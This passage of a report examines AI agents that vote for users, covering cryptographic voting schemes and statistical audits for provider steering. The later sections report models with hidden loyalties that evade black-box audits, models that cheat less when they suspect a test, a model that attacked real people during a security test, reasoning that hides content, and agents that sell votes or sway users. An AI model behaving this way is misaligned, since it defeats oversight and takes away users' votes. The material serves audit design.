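The agent should therefore delete the random number once it has voted and keep the choice out of its log. This protects the user from her employer, but it also destroys evidence she might need against the provider. Senator Warner's bill would make agents show their users real-time records of what they did, so a version that covered elections would need an exception for the ballot itself.

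### What a voter should and shouldn't be able to prove

Individual verifiability means a voter can check that the count includes her vote. Encrypted elections usually provide this by publishing all the encrypted ballots, so that each voter can look for her own. But finding her ballot doesn't tell her which vote it contains, so she wouldn't notice if her agent had encrypted a no when she wanted a yes.

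The cryptographer Josh Benaloh devised a way to test the contents. The software must encrypt the ballot before the voter says whether she will cast or challenge it. If she challenges it, the software reveals the random number, she checks the vote on another device, and she discards that ballot and starts again. A challenged ballot never counts, so it is useless as a receipt. In the worked election, if users challenged 1% of the provider's 1.2 million ballots at random, about 360 challenges would reveal the wrong vote. This is a good defence for users who tell their agents how to vote. It can't help much when the agent infers the vote, because the user has nothing definite to compare it with.

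Receipt-freeness is the cryptographic version of Rokkan's second requirement, that voters be unable to prove how they voted. Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra introduced it in 1994, though other cryptographers later showed that the pair's voting scheme didn't achieve it.

*Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2013; first published in 2005) describes three attacks that receipt-freeness doesn't prevent. A coercer can make a voter submit a random ballot, which cancels her choice without revealing it. If the system shows who has voted, he can order her not to vote. He can also demand her secret key so that he can vote in her place. An election is coercion-resistant if he can't tell whether she has obeyed any of these demands.

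Coercion resistance protects a voter from people who pressure her. But the provider doesn't need to pressure a user who lets its agent vote for her, because she has already handed over her key voluntarily.

### Fake credentials

Juels and colleagues' solution is to let voters lie convincingly. Their system works as follows:

1. The registrar gives each voter a secret number, her credential, and publishes an encrypted list of all the credentials.
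2. To vote, she posts an encrypted ballot together with her encrypted credential.
3. If someone threatens her, she makes up a fake credential. She can vote with it while he watches, or give it to him.
4. Once she is alone, she votes with the real one.
5. The officials who count the votes shuffle the ballots, compare the credentials with the list without decrypting them, and discard every ballot with a fake one.

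Voters have to trust the registrar and a majority of the counting officials. They also need an anonymous connection when they vote, or the coercer could see that they had voted again. The counting work grows with the square of the number of voters, so a thousand times as many voters means a million times as much work. Juels and colleagues accepted that this made their scheme practical only for small elections.

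Issuing the credentials is also difficult, because a voter must be sure that hers is real without being able to prove it to anyone else. *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) uses a printing kiosk in a private booth, where voters may not bring phones. For a real credential, the kiosk prints one code, the voter picks an envelope from a stack and scans the random number on it, and the kiosk then prints two more codes. For a fake one, she scans the envelope first, and the kiosk then prints all three codes together.

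The order matters because the first code commits the kiosk before it reads the number on the envelope, so it can produce matching codes only if the credential is genuine. If it reads the number first, it can forge matching codes. The finished slips look the same, so only someone who saw them printed knows which is real. A hidden camera would therefore defeat the scheme. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) compares recording devices at registration to the selfies that some voters take with their ballots.

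Merino and colleagues tried TRIP on 41 doctoral students and called the results promising, though only 42.5% of the students gave its usability a grade of B or better. Most voters have less patience with new technology than doctoral students do.

Fake credentials could help a worker whose employer supplies the assistant that votes for her. She could load a fake credential into it, let it vote as the employer likes, and vote with the real one at home. Fake credentials don't help against a provider she trusts, because she would give its agent the real credential.

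### Replacing a vote in secret

MACI, short for Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, is a voting system for blockchains that PSE developed. Instead of making fake credentials, voters can replace their keys. If a buyer offers a DAO member money to vote no, she can cheat him like this:

1. She registers a key, with which she will sign her votes.
2. Before meeting the buyer, she sends an encrypted message that replaces this key with a new one.
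3. She signs a no vote with the old key and shows him that it has reached the blockchain.
4. She signs a yes vote with the new key.
5. After voting closes, an official called the coordinator decrypts all the messages, ignores the no vote because its key has expired, and counts the yes.

The coordinator also publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they processed every message by the rules and that the total is correct, without revealing anything else. The coordinator therefore can't falsify the result. But they can see every vote, so they could tell the buyer that the member cheated him, and they could also refuse to publish a result they disliked.

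Other systems divide the coordinator's power among a committee. One of them, Interfold, resists coercion only if enough committee members are honest, according to The Defiant's *Vitalik Buterin endorses Interfold privacy protocol*. Buterin considers this dependence unavoidable with present technology.

Secrecy of this kind is fairly cheap. PSE puts the cost of submitting 89 MACI votes at about 2.8 million gas, Ethereum's unit for pricing computation. Each vote therefore costs roughly 31,000 gas, one and a half times as much as a simple payment. Yet PSE reviewed twelve systems, including its own, and rated only four as fully coercion-resistant. Shutter, which more than 850 DAOs have used, encrypts votes until voting closes but doesn't stop voters from proving how they voted.

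MACI lets a voter replace her encrypted vote, so a vote buyer can't be sure how she voted. If her agent holds the key, she can't be sure either, because the agent can show her an encrypted yes on the blockchain and later replace it with a no. One remedy would be to give the agent a key that can vote only once and let only the user replace votes, from a device the provider doesn't control. MACI doesn't currently support delegation, so somebody would have to build this.

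PSE describes the same problem with human delegates, who could publicly endorse one option and secretly vote for another. No system it reviewed yet lets delegates show their votes only to the people who delegated to them. PSE suggests that delegates should vote openly while their supporters stay private, but a personal agent's open vote would expose its user.

### Secure hardware in a vote buyer's hands

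Fake credentials and replaceable keys work only if the voter controls her own secrets. A vote buyer could make her give up that control by using secure hardware called a trusted execution environment. This is a part of a processor designed so that even the computer's owner can't see or change what happens inside it. The chip can also sign an attestation, a statement of which program it is running.

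A buyer could write a program that creates a MACI key inside the sealed area, never shows it to the voter, and signs only the votes he has paid for. The voter registers that key as her own. The attestation lets the buyer check that she can't have replaced the key, and lets her check that the program will pay. Researchers call a group that secretly buys votes in this way a "dark DAO". PSE reports that there are already markets for voting power on Ethereum, where public votes let buyers see what they have paid for.

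An election office could defend itself by issuing credentials in person, as TRIP does, because the buyer's program couldn't tell whether a voter had given it a real credential or a fake one. A DAO whose members live on five continents would find it much harder to issue credentials in person.

A provider could create the same problem by accident. If it ran its agents in secure hardware and let each user download an attestation of how her agent had voted, her employer could demand a copy. A proof that convinces only her would be safer. For example, the provider could prove that *either* the agent voted yes *or* whoever made the proof knows the user's secret key. She knows she didn't make the proof herself, so the agent must have voted yes, but her employer can't rule out that she made it.

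Such proofs are easy to get wrong. Juels and colleagues found a flaw in an earlier scheme in which a smartcard answered a random challenge from the voter. The answer was supposed to convince only her, since she had picked the challenge, but a coercer could choose the challenge for her in advance, and the answer would then convince him too.

### Buterin's proposal and the case for voting yourself

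Buterin combined several of these tools in a proposal for DAOs, posted on X on 21 February 2026. *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (Rodrigues, 2026) reports his argument that DAOs face thousands of decisions in many fields, while few members have time to master even one. Members therefore hand their votes to a few large delegates and lose their influence. Buterin would give each member a personal language model that infers how to vote from her writing, conversations and stated views. When unsure, the model would explain the question and ask her.

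The model would vote anonymously using a zero-knowledge proof of eligibility. In Semaphore, which works this way, each member has an entry on a public list. Her software proves that it knows the secret behind one of the entries, without showing which one, and attaches a tag calculated from that secret and the particular poll. If she votes twice in the same poll, the tag repeats and the system rejects the second vote.

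These proofs hide a voter from people she doesn't want to tell. Rodrigues writes that they guard against coercion and bribery, but Semaphore's voters can still prove how they voted, so a buyer could ask for that proof. Buterin's proposal would also need something like MACI's replaceable votes.

Some decisions depend on information that a DAO can't publish, such as a job application. Buterin would let members' models read it inside a protected computation that releases only their judgements. Secure hardware is one way to do this. Another is multi-party computation, which *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) defines as several parties with private inputs x₁, …, xₙ jointly calculating

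y = f(x₁, …, xₙ)

so that nobody learns more about the others' inputs than y itself reveals.

To count votes, for example, a member's software writes a yes as 1, splits it into 58, −31 and −26, and sends each number to a different server. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and the three sums together give the number of yes votes. Real systems choose the numbers so that nobody can learn the vote from just one of them. Addition is easy because each server can do it alone, but multiplication usually requires the servers to exchange data, and a language model multiplies billions of numbers to produce a single word. Even Interfold, which calculates on encrypted votes and doesn't run a language model, can so far only add them, because multiplication is too demanding.

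The developers of a planned voting system called BeTrueCore reject voting by AI. In *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, they agree with Buterin about low turnout and concentrated power but want people to express their values directly. They would let AI read the records, like a notary, but never vote. Their objection to inferred votes is sound, since nobody can misinterpret a user who casts her own vote.

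Their alternative is less convincing. Participants would have to make seven decisions a day, taking up to two hours, which most DAO members would surely refuse to do. The system would also give more weight to people whose ethical judgements it rated highly, so whoever designed the ratings would have a good deal of power over the result. It doesn't exist yet. Buterin takes the worry about dependence seriously, and *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, a podcast from May (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), discusses the risk of relying too much on automated systems.

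### What a technical proof can establish

A user who lets an AI model vote on her behalf may want to know whether the provider ran the model it promised, whether that model received her instructions, and whether it is loyal to her. Technical proofs can show the first two, but they can't show that the model is loyal.

| Question | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Did this model run? | Yes, if she trusts the chip's maker | Yes, but at great cost for a large model |
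| Did it receive her instructions? | Yes, if the attestation covers everything the model read | Yes, if the proof covers everything the model read |
| Is it loyal to her? | No | No |

Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford prototype that uses secure hardware. The user's laptop creates a new key for the session, agrees on a shared secret with the sealed area of a cloud server, and checks the server's attestation. The laptop can then send encrypted questions that the server's owner can't read.

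The attestation guards only against changes to what it covers. If it identifies the model but not the system prompt, the provider can run the promised model and tell it to oppose the data-centre tax. Even if it also covers the prompt, the provider can still send the model slanted search results, because those come from outside the sealed area.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the user wouldn't have to trust a chip. The provider publishes a fingerprint *h* of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. For each vote, it proves that it knows weights *w* such that

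fingerprint(w) = h and M(w, x) = y

where M is the calculation the model performs, x is everything it read and y is its answer. The weights stay secret, and so can the user's instructions. Models often choose their words partly at random, so the proof must also fix the random numbers, or the provider could run the model repeatedly until it produced the vote it wanted.

These proofs take far more computing than producing the answer does. If one proof took ten minutes on a single processor, proving one answer for each of the provider's 1.2 million users would take 200,000 processor-hours. An agent that reads forty pages and searches the web gives many answers before it votes. An "optimistic" method needs less computing because it accepts each result unless somebody recalculates it and objects within a set time. But whoever recalculates a vote has to see what the model read, which would include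 the user's political views.

Neither method shows that a model behaves well. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, notes that engineers can verify a simple rule-based program against its specification but can't yet do this for a language model with 13 billion weights. *Auditor in a box*, a proposal for running a language model in secure hardware on behalf of two parties who distrust each other, says attestation can establish that the right model is running, but treats whether the model does what people expect as a problem of alignment. So a developer could train its model to oppose data-centre taxes and still pass every technical check without lying.

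### Running the model at home

A user could avoid the provider's servers by downloading an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and running it on her own computer. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Buterin describes building his own system this way. He runs models locally where possible, keeps his files at home, and isolates programs from one another.

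When a model runs locally, the provider can't edit its system prompt overnight, replace it the week before a vote, or send late reminders to one party's supporters. Because everyone has the same weights, outsiders can also test an identical copy for as long as they like. But any bias from training remains in the downloaded model, and finding it requires testing how the model votes. If millions of people downloaded the same model, its developer could have steered all their votes by training a bias into it before release.

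The user also still depends on what her agent reads and installs. Buterin's post quotes security researchers who examined "skills", add-ons that teach an agent new tasks, and found malicious instructions in roughly 15% of them.

The usual objection to running a voting agent at home is the cost. The newsletter writer figue estimates in *Conversations-32* that matching a $2,400-a-year AI subscription at home takes about $250,000 of hardware. Over five years, that is $50,000 a year before electricity, or about twenty times the price of the subscription. But the subscription is for people who use AI heavily all day, so voting at home would cost less. An agent that votes twice a year could run a smaller model overnight, though it might misunderstand a complicated measure more often.

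A local agent can also ask a larger remote model for help. Faridi (2026), in *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Unveils “Paranoid Mode” Privacy Stack For AI Agents*, describes Buterin's experimental way of doing this. The agent pays anonymously, hides where the request comes from, and rewrites the question on the user's device to remove personal details. The remote provider then can't easily pick out users whose politics it dislikes, but it could still give everyone who asked about the data-centre tax the same slanted answer.

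### Publishing totals without exposing users

If users can't safely hold proof of how their own agents voted, officials could publish combined results for many agents. Each encrypted ballot would carry a hidden label for the provider, and the count would produce a total for each provider. In the worked election, flipping 3% of an evenly divided group's votes would reduce support for the tax among the provider's users from 50% to 47%. Chance alone would typically move the share in a group of 1.2 million by only about 0.05 percentage points. The provider's users might really dislike the tax more than other people do, but investigators could still use the figure to decide where to look.

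The labels have to be reliable, because a provider that steers votes would want to leave off its label or use a rival's. Officials could require every agent to register and to sign its ballots with a key that identifies the provider but not the user.

Publishing the agents' reasons would be more informative but also more dangerous. A reason that mentions a user's night shifts at the hospital could identify her in a small town. Published reasons could also serve as receipts. Juels and colleagues excluded write-in candidates from their system because a coercer can order a voter to write in a particular random string, then look for it in the results. An employer could tell a worker to put an odd phrase in her agent's instructions, then search for it in the published reasons.

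Agents' reasons can identify their users even when chosen from a fixed list, because twenty boxes to tick allow more than a million combinations, enough to assign each worker a different one. Published ballots with many questions can identify voters in the same way. Officials should publish how many agents gave each reason, but never the combination that any one agent chose.

Totals can also reveal how individuals voted when groups are small. If five people in a village use the same provider and all vote no, the total reveals every vote. If each has a 90% chance of voting no, all five do so 59% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for a group of fifty. Even when a group is divided, an employer who knows how nine of his ten workers voted can work out the tenth vote by subtraction. The number of ballots can also reveal that somebody disobeyed an order not to vote.

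Officials could publish only citywide totals and add a random error of about twenty votes to each. The error would hide any one person in a group of fifty but barely change a total based on 1.2 million. Officials could also combine providers with fewer than, say, a thousand users into one group. But the published totals would then not show separate results for an employer that runs a voting assistant for its forty staff, so an election office would need the power to inspect such an employer's system directly.

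## Testing whether agents vote as their users would

Published totals for each provider can't show whether a company has steered its agents against the data-centre tax or whether its customers dislike the tax. To find out, somebody has to ask a sample of users how they would vote and compare their answers with how their agents voted.

### Fidelity and the direction of errors

Fidelity is how often an agent votes as its user would have voted. An agent that matches its user on eight questions out of ten has a fidelity of 80%. Fidelity is a reasonable measure of competence but a poor measure of steering, because it doesn't show which way the errors went.

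Suppose 1,000 users are split evenly on the tax. If their agents get 200 votes wrong, 100 in each direction, fidelity is only 80%, but the tax still gets 500 votes. A rival's agents with 95% fidelity would distort the result more if all 50 of their errors went against the tax, leaving it with 450 votes.

An earlier proposal by Jarrett and colleagues, described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), instead defines faithful representation by the outcome. An agent should bring about the same collective decision as its user would have in person. Under this standard, errors that cancel out are harmless, but so is steering in an election that isn't close. In either case, a user whose agent voted the wrong way has still lost their vote. An audit should therefore count errors in each direction separately.

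### What the experiments have measured

*Training AI to Govern for Us*, by Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, describes one of the most direct tests of fidelity. Thirty Stanford undergraduates in a class each voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their answers would later be used as a test. They then explained their views to agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and software added each student's explanation to their agent's system prompt. On average, the agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

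Two agents got all ten proposals right. One student had noticed that her agent kept asking about subjects she had already covered, so she told it to ask her ten quick questions that she would find hard. The other student had his agent argue with him and make him defend his answers. If every agent had a 62% chance of getting each proposal right, a class of thirty would produce two or more perfect scores only about 3% of the time. The students' methods may have helped, though two cases are too few to be sure.

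A coin flip is also a weak baseline. If the students split 65 to 35 on a typical proposal, an agent that had no information about its user and always voted with the class majority would have matched 65% of the votes.

Gudiño-Rosero used a harder benchmark in an experiment first published in 2024. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 people had chosen between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on the choices of half the people, then had them predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political orientation. The best model was right 77% of the time. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models predicted choices better than a rule which assumed that people always prefer the policies of the candidate on their own side.

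Those models are now very old, so current agents may well do better. More worryingly, all six predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives or centrists, even when Gudiño-Rosero balanced the groups in the training data. Uneven accuracy can shift a result without anyone intending it. If half the users are liberals who all support the tax and half are conservatives who all oppose it, agents that get 20% of the liberals' votes wrong and 30% of the conservatives' will record 55% support instead of 50%.

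Agents with little information about their users may also fall back on the model's defaults. Low and colleagues built Habermolt, a public website where agents take part in discussions for absent users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes, from which it can later write opinions without consulting her. Opinions written this way were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 is the maximum) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents hosted elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, produced equally similar opinions. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong, but the pattern is what one would expect if the models were filling gaps in the notes with their own assumptions.

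Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, put this idea into a formula. The view an agent expresses is, on average,

λθ + (1 − λ)μ

where θ is the user's view, μ is what the model assumes about people in general, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the user reveals more. On a scale from 0 to 10, let an agent vote yes for any view above 5. A user at 6 would vote for the tax. If the model assumes 2 and λ is 0.7, her agent arrives at 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 and votes no. A provider that wanted more no votes could lower μ through training. If μ were already low, it could simply have its agents ask fewer questions.

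### Satisfied users and bargaining agents

Users can be happy with agents that don't vote as they would, so asking about satisfaction is easier than testing fidelity but doesn't measure it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) had 746 Americans divide budgets among AI safety priorities using three methods. In one, participants joined a discussion with four AI agents; in another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them; and in another, they gave their views to a single AI model that wrote the budget alone. Each person tried all three methods, in random order, and rated them out of ten.

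| Process | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Joining the discussion | 7.6 |
| Sending an agent | 6.9 |
| Giving views to a single AI | 6.1 |

Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately. But their accuracy ratings explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between sending an agent and speaking for themselves. The study didn't test how often an agent would have voted as its user did.

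Anthis and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 5,947 discussions among agents for invented people, and scored how close each group's budget came to what each person wanted, out of 100. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 30, 30, 20 and 20, the score would be 90, because a tenth of the money went to a different priority. Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages or cooperate less, and when they spoke later. A provider could therefore weaken one side by making that side's agents briefer and more cooperative, even if every agent stated its user's view correctly. If agents negotiate before they vote, auditors would need to measure each agent's influence as well as its fidelity to its user.

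Hall, Fleming and Mayhew saw other problems when they put their students' agents into a simulated legislature a week after the first test. Each agent had 100 tokens and could buy or sell votes on three divisive proposals, and the software enforced the deals. The students could watch but not intervene. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its user cared least about and spent the proceeds on the other two. Its user thought he would have wanted that. Another voted against every one of its user's preferences and gave no clear reason. Many agents paid others that already agreed with them.

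A simple count of matches would mark the first agent's sale as an error. In a DAO that allows such trades, auditors would have to ask users which questions matter most to them and decide beforehand how to count a traded vote. In a public election, a sale should count as a violation even if the user is happy with the price.

### Comparing votes in pairs

Waiting for users to complain would not reveal much. Of 91 people who had submitted an opinion through Habermolt's own agents, only eight had ever revised one. Even a revision is ambiguous, because Low and colleagues can't tell whether the agent had misrepresented its user or she had changed her mind. An election office would do better to run an audit like this:

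1. It draws users at random and doesn't tell the provider whom it has chosen. It invites them by post, since an agent may read its user's email.
2. Each user reads the official description of the measure and records her own vote where her agent can't see it.
3. Her agent votes as usual.
4. The office compares the two votes, adds the pair to its counts and deletes the link to her name. In the election it counts her own vote instead of the agent's.

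Pairs that match contain no information about direction, so the test uses only the disagreements. Let *b* be the number of users who voted yes but whose agents voted no, and *c* the number for whom it was the other way round. If errors are equally likely in both directions, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

will lie outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. Statisticians call this McNemar's test.

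For example, suppose the office samples 1,740 users whose agents err 20% of the time, which gives 348 disagreements. If the provider has pushed a net 3% of its users' votes from yes to no, about 200 of the errors should be against the tax and 148 for it. Then z is 52/√348, or 2.8. The gap will vary by chance from audit to audit, but z will pass 1.96 about 80% of the time. This percentage is the test's power, its chance of detecting a push of that size.

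The number of users needed for 80% power at the 5% level is roughly

n = 7.85 × e/d²

where *e* is the agents' error rate and *d* is the net push.

| Error rate | Net push | Users needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 points | 435 |
| 20% | 3 points | 1,740 |
| 38%, as in the Stanford class | 3 points | 3,310 |
| 20% | 1 point | 15,700 |

Steering is easier to detect when agents make fewer honest mistakes. The push in the worked election was three points, and a provider with 1.2 million users has plenty of people to sample. A one-point push would be much harder to detect. If one in five people agreed to take part, the office would have to invite 8,700 to get 1,740 answers. Those who agreed might also have firmer views than the rest, which would make the provider's agents look more accurate than they are.

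### Separating steering from ordinary error

When users aren't evenly divided, random errors can look like steering in this test, because they take more votes from the majority than they add to it. If 60% of users support the tax and agents get one vote in five wrong, only 56% of the agents' votes will support it. The audit would then show a four-point push against the tax, more than the three points it was designed to detect, even though nobody had steered the agents.

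An error rate of *e* moves support from *p* to p + e(1 − 2p), which is closer to 50% as long as agents do better than chance. At the Stanford class's error rate of 38%, support of 60% would fall to 52.4%.

One correction is to compare error rates instead of error counts. In the example, agents got 20% of the supporters' votes wrong and 20% of the opponents', so there is no sign that they favored either side. Unequal rates would be more suspicious, but they could still come from a model that understands one side better, as the Brazilian models did.

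The office therefore needs a comparison with agents or questions that the provider had no reason to steer. If the provider's agents cut support for the tax from 60% to 53%, and other companies' agents cut it from 60% to 56%, the provider's agents cut it by three points more. Both figures are uncertain, so detecting that difference takes about twice as many users from each company, or nearly 3,500 at an error rate of 20%. The other companies' users may also be harder or easier to predict, and their models may lean the same way as the provider's.

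The same agents' record on other questions can help with both problems, and a court could also use it as evidence of self-dealing. The office could include a non-political question, such as which of two films users would rather watch. But political questions may be harder, so neither comparison is enough alone.

Long ballots also raise the risk of false accusations. An office that tested twenty questions at the 5% level would accuse an honest provider about once per election on average. Before the vote, it should name the questions that affect the provider's business, and it should demand stronger evidence on the rest. Even a well-established lean could be bias rather than steering.

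### Looking for a hidden objective

An audit of real votes finds a problem only after the agents have voted, but testing the model itself might find one earlier. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, some researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and others tried to discover it with different amounts of access. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), tools that break down a model's internal activity into recognisable features could recover the objective, but asking the model directly didn't work under realistic conditions.

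Lamerton and Roger studied covert loyalty to one person, which is closer to political steering. They trained small open-weight models to favour a particular politician, but only with users who already held certain extreme views. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 2.5% of the others. Otherwise the models behaved like ordinary assistants.

They then tried five ways of questioning the models from outside. Every method failed when the auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, even if they knew what kind of user triggered the loyalty. When they knew whom it favoured, the best detection rate was 17%. Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model could pick out the planted examples, but it became less precise as the proportion of harmless data grew.

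An automated auditor given both the politician and the trigger provoked behaviour that looked loyal in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main trained models. But it also did so in 70% of its conversations with the smallest model before any loyalty training. Like the audit of votes, a test for hidden objectives therefore needs a comparison with a model that has none.

The importance of knowing who benefits is mildly encouraging for voting agents, because auditors can start with the provider's published financial interests and look for loyalty on questions that affect them. Published interests wouldn't reveal a candidate or cause that an owner privately favours, though. It is less encouraging that the models were small and their behaviour extreme. A large model that leaned slightly against one tax might be harder to catch, because each of its votes would look like a fair guess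 at what the user wanted.

### Agents that suspect a test

A mock election before polling day would give officials time to act on the results, but an agent may behave differently if it recognises the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined this problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

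A model can suspect a test and still behave as usual, so the 96% doesn't show that test results are worthless. Other evidence suggests that suspicion sometimes changes behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it tended to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut the cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

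Anthropic's own review found that the model's suspicion of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. A voting audit would need that estimate more than the share of transcripts affected.

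Models can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes that nothing is real. Officials should therefore take it seriously if agents lean against the tax in a mock election, though they learn much less if the agents vote faithfully.

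Auditing real votes avoids most of this difficulty, because an audited vote looks to the agent like any other. It also protects against a provider that programs its agents to recognise test accounts, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. This works only while the sample stays secret, so a user who tells her agent that she has joined an audit has to leave the audit.

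Reading the agent's written reasoning is a poor substitute for testing, because an agent could decide against the tax without mentioning the reason. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could also solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models.

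### Who should run the audit

A provider should test its own agents, but the public need not trust a test in which the provider clears itself. An election office is better placed to run an audit, because it can draw the sample and compare the votes without the provider's help. But the office may answer to a government that has its own opinion on the tax, so it should publish its method and questions before the vote and let statisticians chosen by different parties check the counts afterwards.

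Investigators can count disagreements without access to the model, but they need access to explain them. They would need the system prompts, search settings, rules for abstaining and a working copy of the model that voted, which the company might otherwise retire. To look for a hidden objective, they would also want the training data and the model's weights. Casper and colleagues argue that questioning a model from outside isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Lamerton and Roger cite this argument, and their results support it.

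Companies can reasonably object that this material includes trade secrets and users' conversations. Auditors could inspect it on the company's premises and take away only their findings. They would also need enough time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers say they get far less time than before to study models ahead of release. If a company replaced its model a week before polling day, months of earlier testing would be nearly useless, so auditors would need early access to the version that would be voting.

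### Users who have no settled view

The audit assumes that a user knows how she would vote, but often she doesn't. Hall, Fleming and Mayhew found that they weren't sure what they thought on many issues. Sometimes Claude put into words a principle that felt right, and sometimes they seemed to be letting it do the thinking for them. They compare this with Edmund Burke's 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, where he said that a representative owes them his judgement as well as his effort. But Burke's voters knew when his judgement differed from theirs, and by 1780 he had so little support that he gave up the contest for his seat. If a user believes she always held an opinion that came from her agent, she won't know to dismiss the agent for it.

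An agent can influence its user just by asking questions. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, by Low and Duys, gives the example of banning social media for children under 15. A parent leans toward the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. If the parent then adopts the view those questions drew out, auditors who compare parent and agent will find perfect fidelity, even though the provider chose the answer.

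People's views do change during such conversations. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants who sent an agent changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points, compared with 15.4 for those who joined the discussion themselves. Discussion is supposed to change minds, and some people would have given a different budget the second time anyway, so these changes don't necessarily mean that anyone was manipulated.

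Recording users' votes before they discuss the measure with their agents would avoid part of the problem, but an agent may have been shaping its user's opinions for months. Officials could measure the influence of a single conversation by randomly assigning volunteers to discuss the tax with either the provider's agent or a rival's, then comparing how the volunteers themselves voted. This compares different people rather than pairs of votes, so detecting a three-point difference takes about 4,360 volunteers in each group.

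Auditors should also ask some users the same question twice, a few weeks apart. If 15% of them change their answers, an agent that disagrees with its user 20% of the time is doing about as well as one could expect.

Users should be free to answer that they have no settled view. The agent's vote then can't be checked against a correct one, and the safest agent would ask the user or abstain. If agents vote anyway, the office can still compare how those votes divide across providers. Suppose 300 undecided users of one provider produce 200 votes against the tax and 100 for it, while a rival's undecided users divide evenly. The office then has good reason to ask for the first provider's system prompt, even though no single vote can be shown to be wrong.
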